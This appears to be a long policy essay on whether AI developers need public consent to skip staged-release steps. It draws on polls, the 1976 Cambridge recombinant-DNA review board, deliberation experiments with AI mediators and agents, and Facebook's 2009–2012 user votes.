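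Congress has not yet delegated to companies the authority to skip a stage on the basis of their own review instead of public consent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author. The new version would let states keep stricter laws.

Congress has not considered how much risk the public should bear, so companies that review their own releases are not applying a judgment Congress made. Defenders of company review could reply that Congress knows what developers are doing and has chosen not to stop them, but its inaction only makes a release lawful.

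### A rule agreed in advance

Company review might be enough if the public had already agreed to the rule that the company applies. Suppose a legislature or a citizens' assembly adopted this one:

> After a rival's launch, a developer may shorten the stage in which selected partners fix their software only if the partners have fixed 80% of the serious flaws they found and outside testers confirm that the rival's model will help anyone exploit such flaws.

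The case for this arrangement is strong because it would keep the speed and secrecy of company review but leave the value judgement to the public. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) supports a similar division of work between the public and experts. Rose works at IBM and used to work at Meta, so he has seen the question from the industry's side.

A rule made in advance may also be fairer than a vote on each override. Before a race begins, nobody knows which company will fall behind or which customers will be demanding its model, so legislators, developers and members of the public have less reason to shape the rule in their own favour. The rule is also easier to stick to afterwards.

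For the company's decision to count as carrying out public consent, the arrangement would need several features:

- **An outside author.** People at risk, or a body entitled to act for them, have to approve the rule. The developer can draft it.
- **A condition outsiders can check.** "80% of serious flaws" is usable if the rule also defines "serious". A vaguer condition would leave the decision with the company.
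- **No changes during a release.** A developer must not be able to loosen the rule and then announce that it has met it.
- **An independent check on the facts.** Whoever confirms that the partners have repaired their software needs the power to hold back the model.
- **An end date.** The public has to be able to withdraw its permission or change the rule, perhaps every year.

The main objection is that nobody can foresee every model. Mohr had agreed to let that surgeon operate, but not on that ear. Similarly, a rule about software flaws doesn't cover a model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens. In that case, the company should keep to its original schedule until the people who wrote the rule have dealt with the new danger.

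A company can also exploit a rule that leaves room for judgement. Anthropic's research threshold, for instance, left room for the company to count what it expected from future models. An independent checker with power over the release would reduce this problem.

With these safeguards, advance consent to a rule seems sufficient, and the company's reviewers would then be carrying out a public decision. The European Union's code of practice is perhaps the closest existing arrangement, since outsiders helped to draft it, but it leaves developers a lot of freedom to decide which risks are acceptable.

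### An invented case

The following case is invented. A developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and has announced four stages:

1. Its own staff and outside testers use the model.
2. Sixty organisations that maintain critical software use it for eight weeks. They have to repair 90% of the serious flaws they find before the next stage.
3. For six weeks, 100,000 business customers use it while the developer watches for misuse.
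4. Everyone gets access.

In the third week of stage two, a rival releases a similar model to the public. The sixty partners have repaired 40% of the serious flaws they have found so far. The developer's reviewers conclude that its filters work well and that attackers can already use the rival's model. They propose immediate general release, which would cut five weeks from stage two and skip stage three.

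| View | What it would require before general release | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own review decides | Executives approve the findings under the company's safety framework and publish their reasons | The company |
| Government decides | A public authority tests the model and applies published criteria to the override | The authority, if a law gives it that power |
| The company consults the public | The company asks a representative sample, including non-users, and answers the result publicly | The company |
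| A citizens' assembly decides | The developer follows a rule that an assembly has already made, or keeps to the schedule until an assembly can meet | The assembly, if its decision is binding |
| People have legal rights | The developer gives notice of the override, takes comments and replies to serious objections | A court, if the developer breaks the procedure or its own schedule |

The reviewers' argument about the rival depends on a fact that they should have to prove. If the rival has published its weights without any safeguards, attackers gain little from a second model. But suppose that both models have filters, and that attackers have a 10% chance of defeating each one in a given month. If the two chances are independent, the chance that attackers defeat at least one is:

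1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%

The second release would almost double the risk. The increase would be smaller if the same trick worked on both models, though attackers would then have two powerful tools to choose from.

Under the 80% rule from the previous section, the developer could not go ahead. Its partners are only halfway to the required share, and the rival's model has filters that stop it from helping just anyone. Company staff and an outside checker could establish both facts in a day or two, without convening anyone. If the developer's real concern is that too few defenders have the tool, it could invite another 500 organisations into stage two without changing the other stages.

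*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question suggested that China might take the lead as a result. This is evidence against an argument the developer might make, that the public would want it to keep up with its competitors, although the survey concerned competition between countries rather than companies.

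### What the company gains and what others lose

A company can review a model honestly and still approve an override that is bad for everyone else. Suppose the early release in the invented case would earn the developer an extra $300 million and be worth $200 million to users. It would also add one percentage point to the chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. The company would bear 5% of that expected harm through lawsuits and lost business.

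| | The company | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $300 million | $500 million |
| Expected harm | $50 million | $1,000 million |
| Result | **$250 million gain** | **$500 million loss** |

The company profits as long as its 5% share of the expected harm is below $300 million, so the total expected harm could be almost $6 billion. Society as a whole benefits only if the total is below $500 million. So the company could gain from an override that added nearly six percentage points to the chance of the attack, even though the public should accept no more than half a point.

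These numbers favor the company, since some of its extra $300 million would probably come from the rival's customers and not be a gain to society. But executives may care about people outside the company, and a fixed safety framework may stop them from acting on the calculation. The example shows a conflict of interest but doesn't prove that any particular review was dishonest.

Making the company pay for all the damage would reduce the conflict, because it would then face an expected cost of $1 billion and refuse the override. But Steven Shavell explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why liability fails to deter someone who can't pay. A company worth $20 billion could lose at most that amount, so its expected cost would be $200 million, and the override would still be profitable.

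Paying compensation is also different from having permission. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), distinguish between rights that nobody may take without the owner's agreement and rights that others may infringe if they pay. Letting developers pay compensation instead of getting permission may be reasonable when a shop loses a day of business, but it is much less reasonable when people die, because the victims can't receive the money.

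### Whether a delay needs the same consent

Delays can harm people too. A hospital that has to wait another month for a model may be attacked through a flaw that the model would have found. If an override needs public consent because it affects people who have no say, a delay may seem to need consent too.

There are good reasons to require public consent for an override but not for every delay. An override imposes a new danger, while a delay usually withholds something that people had no right to demand. A developer can also reverse a delay, but it can't retrieve published weights or undo an attack. And if every delay needed consent, a developer that found a fault just before launch would have to release a model it thought unsafe while it waited for permission to stop.

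The public seems to value both AI's benefits and a slower pace of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted on 16–18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI but wanted its development to slow down.

A developer can also delay for too long. Suppose that releasing a defensive tool would bring $1 billion in benefits and $300 million in expected harm. If the developer receives only 1% of the benefits but bears 5% of the harm, it gains $10 million and loses $15 million. It would withhold the tool, although society would be $700 million better off if the tool were released.

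A short delay shouldn't need consent, but the developer should give its reasons and a date for the next decision. A longer delay needs more justification, because an indefinite one amounts to a ban. A delay ordered by a government, as with Fable 5 in June, also needs more justification, because the government is overruling people who want to offer and use the model. Delaying public access while the developer's partners keep theirs needs close attention too. It may be the safest course, but it gives the partners an advantage over everyone who is waiting.

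### Whose consent counts

Customers are the easiest group to ask, but they have the weakest claim to decide for everyone because they receive most of the direct benefits and can usually stop using the product. Their agreement could settle whether ChatGPT should have a new feature that affects only its users, but not whether other people should face more cyberattacks.

Citizens of the developer's country have a better claim, because their legislature can regulate the company and they share in the consequences. But if the developer is American, those citizens are only about 4% of the world's population. Some political theorists would give a say to everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle, taken seriously, would include almost everybody, because nobody can tell who will be affected until after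 the decision. His argument applies well to a release that might lead to attacks anywhere.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much is at stake for people abroad, because it gave its partners a head start in repairing their software. The partners that joined in June came from more than 15 countries, but the United Nations has 193 members. Unless the original partners came from many other countries, most countries probably had no organisation in the programme.

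Many people outside it still benefited. When the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, it protects computers all over the world. But repairs to shared software don't fix flaws in a program that a bank in Nairobi wrote for itself. A published repair can also show attackers where to look on computers whose owners haven't installed it yet.

Choosing the partners is therefore a political judgement as well as a technical one. An American company may think first of the firms that run software for American consumers, while people in a smaller country might prefer their own government's cybersecurity agency to have the model. If Anthropic gave the model to one government and refused it to a hostile neighbour, it would be taking a position in their dispute. Anthropic may have had sensible reasons for each choice, but the people who had to wait had no say in it.

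Those inside and outside such a programme may also want different things from an override. Partners that have had the model for weeks might prefer a longer head start. The bank in Nairobi might want general access sooner so that it can check its own program or, preferably, a place among the partners. Asking the public as a single group whether to skip a stage could produce an average that hides this disagreement.

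Abiri's remedy is of limited help here. He wants rules for AI to come from institutions that a political community already recognises as authoritative, but the world's population has no such institution with power over AI developers. For now, the best available arrangement may be national laws that give foreigners the same notice and comment rights as citizens, along with early access for defenders in countries without a major developer. That would protect people abroad better than they are protected today, but it would not amount to their consent.

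### Why a poll is not consent

The polls of autumn 2026 would not help a company that tried to avoid these problems by pointing to public opinion. The table gives results from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and an AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Austin cites the Wall Street Journal's poll, and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the exit poll.

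| Poll | Sample and date | Question, as reported | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | US adults, published 30 September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Which of four options on the pace of development comes closest to your view? | 30% stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", 47% slow down |
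| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 US adults, four days to 20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | US adults, published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| Wall Street Journal | Americans, reported 12 October | Do you favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place? | 63% in favour |
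| NBC exit poll | Midterm voters, 3 November | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

A developer that skipped a stage and said the public would have agreed would have to show why these answers should be discounted. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% also said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief among the people under a power that those who hold it use it rightfully, and the 74% figure is strong evidence of a problem with legitimacy in that sense.

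The wording still calls for caution. The Wall Street Journal question covers both AI development and data centres, and some people may care only about data centres. Austin gives neither its sample size nor its exact wording. In another Reuters/Ipsos question, 73% thought it more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, but few people would say they opposed safety and responsibility. None of these pollsters asked about a particular model, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could still want hospitals to have a tool that finds flaws in their software.

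Even a perfectly worded poll wouldn't be consent. The 1,277 people in the Reuters/Ipsos sample gave their opinions, but nobody had authorised them to give permission for the other 270 million American adults. They didn't see a model's test results or hear from people who disagreed, and their answers weren't binding. If 80% of a sample favoured an override, the developer would know more about public opinion but would still need authority from another source. A poll can therefore more easily cast doubt on a claim that the public would agree than replace the public's agreement.

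The midterm election of 3 November gave people power because voters chose a new Congress. Lau and colleagues write that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, though it is unclear what form this will take.

Observers disagree about what the voters meant. CBS News (2026) described the election as clearly a referendum on Trump, with the economy as a major cause of his party's losses. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, thought AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash. An investment analyst quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Reports also differ on whether the NBC question concerned data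 centres alone or AI and data centres together. No developer or official could infer from such a result that voters had permitted or refused a particular override.

Some voters made decisions about AI more directly. The Free Press Journal, citing a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states. Voters went against the industry in every contest but one, though other trackers have different totals. Some of the measures only advise officials, but others ban construction or require voters to approve a data centre before a company can build it. Requiring voter approval comes close to consent, because local people can refuse a specific project beforehand. A similar vote on an AI release would be much harder to organise, since the people it might harm don't all live in one town.

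## Whether members of the public can judge a release well and in time

Members of the public might have the right to refuse an override and still be bad at deciding when to use it. They could misjudge a technical risk, take so long that the decision no longer matters, or need evidence that is dangerous to share. Each doubt needs its own answer, since better teaching won't make an assembly meet sooner and a faster vote won't help its members judge whether a filter works.

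### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to judge a new technology that scientists disagreed about. Biologists had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, graded such work by how much physical containment it needed, from P1 (least) to P4 (most). Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for this work in the middle of the crowded city.

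After two public hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The council also decided to set up a board to examine the research. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have tried to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of biologists because he doubted he could find any who hadn't taken a side.

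Sullivan picked local residents instead. They included a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and an infectious disease doctor. The city's health commissioner chaired the board. Accounts differ on whether it had eight or nine members, but at least five had worked in health care or helped to oversee it. A lottery would probably have produced a less expert group, which weakens the case as evidence for citizens' assemblies.

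The board met for five months and cross-examined experts on both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the dispute. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH's guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory workers. It set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering because they were outside its mandate.

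The council ratified the recommendations, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The new ordinance banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

Some evidence suggests that the board judged well. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work had impressed them. But the biologist David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the ordinance prevented him from doing research that the NIH allowed. Fears about the technique faded with experience, so the ordinance may have been stricter than necessary. The board couldn't have known that in 1977, and it did let most of the research go ahead.

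The restrictions also didn't drive the new industry away. Scheffler reports that when the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its executives preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already settled its rules, while it was hard to predict what neighbouring towns would do. They also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT.

The board's task was easier in one respect than an AI panel's would be, because the board could start from detailed public guidelines and ask whether they were enough for Cambridge. A panel on an AI release would need something similar, such as a precise stage condition and an outside report on whether the developer had met it. Without that, lay members would have to design the safety test as well as judge the result.

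### Experiments on deliberation

An experiment can separate the effect of deliberation from the choice of members, which a single case can't do. For *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues had about 130 people from the New Haven area discuss two local issues over a weekend. Half discussed them in the opposite order, so the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who hadn't yet. Discussion only slightly affected opinions about expanding the airport, which was already a prominent issue, but had a much larger effect on opinions about sharing tax revenue between towns, which was not prominent.

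Most people already have a view on whether AI is moving too fast, but few have thought about how many harmless questions a filter should be allowed to block. So deliberation would probably change more minds about the terms of a release than about AI in general.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tested deliberation on a larger scale with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Each round took about 15 minutes:

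1. About five people each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and choose which drafts to show.
3. The group ranked the drafts and criticised the winner.
4. The machine revised the statement in response, and the group ranked the new versions.

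In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen group member who could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a trained facilitator.

More importantly, opinions within groups converged after people deliberated through the machine. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question, so a group split 80–20 scored 60. After deliberation, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But when 372 other people only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement didn't change significantly (−0.5 points). Opinions also converged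 when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, which suggests that mediation mattered more than AI.

Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other traits. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

None of this shows that the participants became better at judging technical risks. The assembly heard no experts, and its questions were about policy and had no correct answers to compare the results with. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group that misunderstands a model's test results could agree on a statement that is clear and popular but wrong.

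A system that searches for agreement could also hide the objection that matters most. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. The Habermas Machine does reasonably well at representing minority views. People in the minority made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. Even so, a panel on a release should publish any serious objection separately, because one member may have noticed a danger that the others missed.

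### Accepting a decision one dislikes

Deliberation may also make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them, a willingness political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this with 181 people in the United States. Some participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on three workplace policies, including a $30 minimum wage. Others explored a chart of other people's predicted positions and listened to recordings of their experiences. The rest did both or neither. Everyone then saw decisions that went against their preferences.

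The chart increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It had no clear effect on support for the policies (0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.28).

However, the chart increased trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so minded more when they lost. A developer that asks people for their views and then overrules them might get a similar reaction.

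The decisions were also fictional. The researchers picked the profiles on each chart so that the crowd seemed to disagree with the viewer. The chart therefore increased trust in results that the researchers had fixed in advance. A developer could use the same method to get people to accept an override that nobody had voted on.

People who took the interview said they had learned more about the topics (0.47 standard deviations), although the AI had only asked them questions. This is a good reason to be cautious about participants' own reports of what they have learned, including what members of the 2023 US Public Assembly on AI said about their own knowledge.

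A better test would use past releases. OpenAI could give several randomly chosen panels the evidence it had before its faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025, mixed with the evidence for updates that caused no trouble. The panels would hear from experts and say which updates they would have held back. Researchers could then compare their answers with those of OpenAI's staff and of people who had read the same evidence on their own. This would test whether lay panels can recognise a bad release and whether deliberation helps.

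### The length and cost of past assemblies

The US government's voluntary review can last up to 30 days, and GPT-5.6 launched publicly 13 days after its limited preview. Most citizens' bodies have taken far longer to do their work.

| Body | Members | Meetings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | Eight or nine | Over five months | Six months from the council's vote to the report |
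| French Citizens' Convention for Climate, 2019–20 | 150 | Seven long weekends | Over eight months from the first session to the proposals |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | 108 | Six weekends | Ten months from the invitations to the final report |
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023 | 40 | Eight days by video | Eight days, plus recruitment |
| Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, 2023 | 200 | Three one-hour sessions | About two weeks, plus recruitment, with no expert evidence |

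Public processes can take even longer when nobody sets a deadline. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-year process in which American patients, doctors and advocates helped to redesign the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The resulting ten-variable formula was widely praised, which suggests that lay people can contribute to a technical decision.

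Cost is a smaller problem. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member, and the French convention cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. In the last section's hypothetical case, the developer stood to earn an extra $300 million from an early release. A $5 million assembly would cost less than 2% of that. The cost would matter more to a small developer, or if every minor update needed an assembly.

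### Answering an override request in 13 days

If a developer asked to skip a stage and wanted an answer in 13 days, a new assembly couldn't give one. The organisers would still be waiting for replies to their invitations, and members would then need time to learn how the model works. A small online assembly could perhaps meet the 30-day limit, but it would have to hurry through the evidence.

A standing panel could judge a release in time, because its members would already have the basic training. The developer would file its request and evidence on the first day. Outside testers would check the evidence for a week. The panel would hear from the testers and from critics over the next three days, then vote on the twelfth day.

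The pool would have to be larger than the panel, since some members would be ill, working or on holiday. If a pool has 60 members, each with an even chance of being free at short notice, and a panel needs 20, the chance that too few can attend is about 0.3%. But 20 people represent a population poorly. A group that makes up 5% of the public has a 36% chance of having nobody on a panel of 20 drawn by simple lottery. Retired people may also find it easier to attend at short notice, so organisers would need to set quotas and pay members for lost wages.

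Members of a standing panel who deal with the same company for two years may also come to trust its staff too much, or resent them. Replacing a quarter of the pool every six months would limit this without losing everyone's experience at once.

Conditions agreed beforehand, such as the last section's 80% rule for repairs, are the fastest option, but they can't settle cases their authors didn't foresee.

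The best arrangement would combine these methods. An assembly would spend several months writing the conditions, checkers would apply them to ordinary requests, and the standing panel would decide the cases the conditions didn't cover. If the panel ran out of time, the developer would keep to its original schedule. A slow panel could still keep a useful tool from people who needed it, but it couldn't let a dangerous one through by missing a deadline. Stopping a release in an emergency wouldn't require the panel's permission.

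### Letting AI agents take part for people

AI could shorten some of these steps. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But people still have to read the statements, write replies and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies the attention this requires as the remaining limit, and describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

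In November 2026, researchers mostly from Google DeepMind published a large test of this idea, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes AI agents that each interview one person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system writes the resulting policy.

The researchers first tested the method in 1,000 discussions among simulated participants about how to govern large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the participants already agreed. Such early agreement would be a serious fault in a panel judging a release, which has to look for reasons to say no. The researchers then had simulated participants divide a budget between four safety priorities, so that giving more to one meant giving less to another.

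Across 5,947 of these budget discussions, an agent had more influence on the result if its instructions told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Influence varied by model too, and was greatest for agents based on Claude Opus 5 and least for those based on Mistral Large. Someone who knew this could therefore get more than an equal say. A developer that supplied the agents for a decision about its own release would have a conflict of interest even if it never changed their instructions.

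The researchers started 6,000 discussions and had to drop 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. A panel of agents might well run into the same problem when judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthis and colleagues recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget, in random order, and rated each one out of ten.

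| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in person with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent argued on their behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI system wrote the policy | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, as measured by a questionnaire after each process. On the ten-point comparison in the table, agents closed a little over half of the gap. The difference in perceived fairness between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

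No participant deliberated with another person, so the experiment can't show whether agents are nearly as good as an assembly. When asked to imagine talking with other people, participants split evenly on whether that or talking with an agent would be better. Four in five were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

### Simulated citizens and real permission

An AI system can invent a member of the public, such as a 55-year-old nurse from Ohio, and predict what she would say about a release. Ten thousand such characters might help a developer notice objections it had missed. But no real person has agreed to the release, so the result is at best a guess about whether people would consent.

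Prediction errors also matter more in a vote than in a brainstorming exercise. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, an AI model used people's interviews to predict their positions on the policies and was right 82% of the time on average. Suppose it is equally accurate for supporters and opponents of an override, and 80% of the public is in favour. The predicted support would be:

0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.692, or 69%

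If the rule required 75% support, the simulated vote would reject an override that the public would have approved. Adding more simulated citizens wouldn't fix this, because each group's errors would still move the result towards an even split.

A real person could authorise an AI agent to vote on a release for her, as shareholders authorise a proxy. She would have to know what the agent will be voting on, see how it votes and be able to withdraw her instructions before the result takes effect. A short interview about AI in general doesn't give the agent permission to approve skipping a stage of a particular model's release. Even if she gave proper instructions, she could authorise the release only on her own behalf, unless a law gave the whole voting body power to decide for everyone.

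A person who lets an agent argue for her would lose some of the chance to change her mind. Participants in the November study changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had argued for them, a small but statistically significant difference. A person could reduce this loss by reading the agents' discussion and voting herself at the end.

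*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would help to run, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If an assembly on an AI release depended on AI agents, it could therefore lose many of the people most likely to oppose the release. Organisers should at least let anyone who prefers to deal with humans do so and take part on the same terms.

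### Judging evidence that is unsafe to publish

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss private information that companies and governments can't readily share with the public. But an agent that kept this information secret couldn't fully explain its vote, so the person it represented would have to trust it. A better first step is to ask how much of the information a human panel needs.

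A panel can often judge a release without seeing the most dangerous information. To judge a filter meant to block help with biological weapons, for example, members need to know how long testers took to get past it, how many other people could do so and how useful the answers were to an attacker. They don't need the prompts that worked. When a panel needs more detail than it can safely make public, there are three main ways to provide it.

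A few members of a public panel could see the full evidence under a duty of secrecy. American criminal courts go further and let jurors see classified evidence without a security clearance, under the security procedures of the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980. If the evidence concerned a biological weapon or an unrepaired software flaw, a government would probably insist on vetting. That can take months, so a standing panel would have to complete it before any request arrived. Officials could also use vetting to exclude their critics. Members who passed couldn't fully explain their reasons in public.

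The risk of a leak grows with the size of the group. If each member independently has a 0.5% chance of revealing something, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with 12 members and 39% with 100. A full assembly may be too large to be shown the most dangerous material safely, although Anthropic already shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees.

Independent experts could read everything, then summarise and explain it for the panel. Under the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can similarly replace classified documents with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. Using experts is faster than vetting a whole panel, but the experts then decide which facts the panel sees. They might leave out a failed test because they think it unimportant, and the panel would not know to ask about it. Two experts with different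 views should therefore write separate summaries, and the panel should be able to send them questions. If both experts depend on AI companies for work, they may still overlook the same problems.

The developer could publish the evidence later, once software companies had fixed the flaws it describes. Outsiders could then check whether the panel and the experts had judged well, and a developer that expected this would have a reason to be honest. But the public would see the evidence too late to affect the release. Some evidence, such as a working method for making a pathogen, may never be safe to publish.

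For an override, the panel could work from two expert summaries while four or five cleared members compared them with the originals. If a summary was misleading, these members could tell the others without revealing the secret. They should also be able to delay the vote until the experts had corrected it, especially before an irreversible release of a model's weights. The developer would publish what it safely could after an agreed period, such as six months.

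## Whether public participation changes decisions

A panel can judge a release well and in time and still have no effect if the developer sticks to its original plan. The consultations AI companies have run so far have changed, at most, some of the rules for how chatbots behave, so the better evidence comes from other fields. That evidence needs careful interpretation, because decision-makers who did what the public wanted might have done so anyway.

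### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook gave itself the right to keep using people's information after they had left the site. When users protested, it backed down and promised them a part in writing its rules. Under the system described in *A Democracy called Facebook*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, Facebook published a draft and invited comments. If more than 7,000 people commented, users could vote on the draft for a week. The result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part; otherwise it was advisory.

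Three of twelve drafts went to a vote, the first of them without a comment period.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against | Adopted them and ended the votes |

The 2009 turnout comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). The June 2012 count comes from the news site Daily Dot, and the December count comes from *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Schrage, Facebook's head of communications.

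Facebook treated similar turnouts differently. In 2009 it waived its 30% turnout rule and accepted a result that favoured its own draft. Its general counsel said the company would consider lowering the threshold (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). The threshold was still 30% in 2012, when users twice voted against Facebook's drafts by about seven to one. This time Facebook applied the rule and adopted the drafts anyway, the last of which abolished the voting system.

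In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012), Schrage argued that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. He had some grounds for this, since the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had set up a website to help people reach the trigger, and Engelmann and colleagues found that many comments around the final vote were copies of the same text. Although his complaint was about the comments, Facebook kept them and abolished the votes.

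Schrage wrote that Facebook had clarified its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing information with its affiliates in response to the comments. Users could therefore influence the wording of a change but couldn't stop it.

### How a threshold can make a binding vote empty

Facebook had about 1.06 billion active users in December 2012, and a result was binding only if 30% of them, or 318 million people, voted. About one user in 1,600 did, so turnout would have had to be 475 times higher for the result to be binding.

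A turnout threshold can also give people a reason not to vote. Suppose a site has 100 users, of whom 25 oppose a draft, 20 support it and 55 don't care. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 45%, the result is binding and the draft loses by 25 to 20. If the supporters don't vote, turnout is 25%, the result is only advisory and the company can still adopt the draft.

The company has a similar incentive, because it stays free to decide if few people hear about the vote. Schrage wrote that Facebook had made substantial efforts to tell users about the vote through emails and their news feeds. But Engelmann and colleagues quote users who found the notice in a spam folder or saw it a day late. They add that Facebook didn't show users that their friends had voted, although messages of that kind had raised turnout in the 2010 congressional elections. Researchers had called the system "democracy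 theatre" as early as 2009, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

The Los Angeles Times explained the first vote more simply, saying that the subject was dull and that finding the differences between the documents took an hour. A public vote on whether to shorten one stage of an AI release could fail for the same reasons.

Some turnout threshold is reasonable, since 589,141 self-selected voters shouldn't settle the rules for a billion people. But Facebook could have left the old rules in force whenever turnout fell short, which would have given it a strong reason to find more voters. It could also have surveyed a few thousand users chosen at random, whose answers would have been better evidence of what most users wanted than the votes of 668,872 people who chose to take part.

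### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In 2003 the British government sponsored "GM Nation?", a national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An independent board ran it, while other teams reviewed the science and the economics. The debate's stated objective, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to "inform decision making". The government pledged to take lay views into account alongside those of its experts, according to the debate's official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues.

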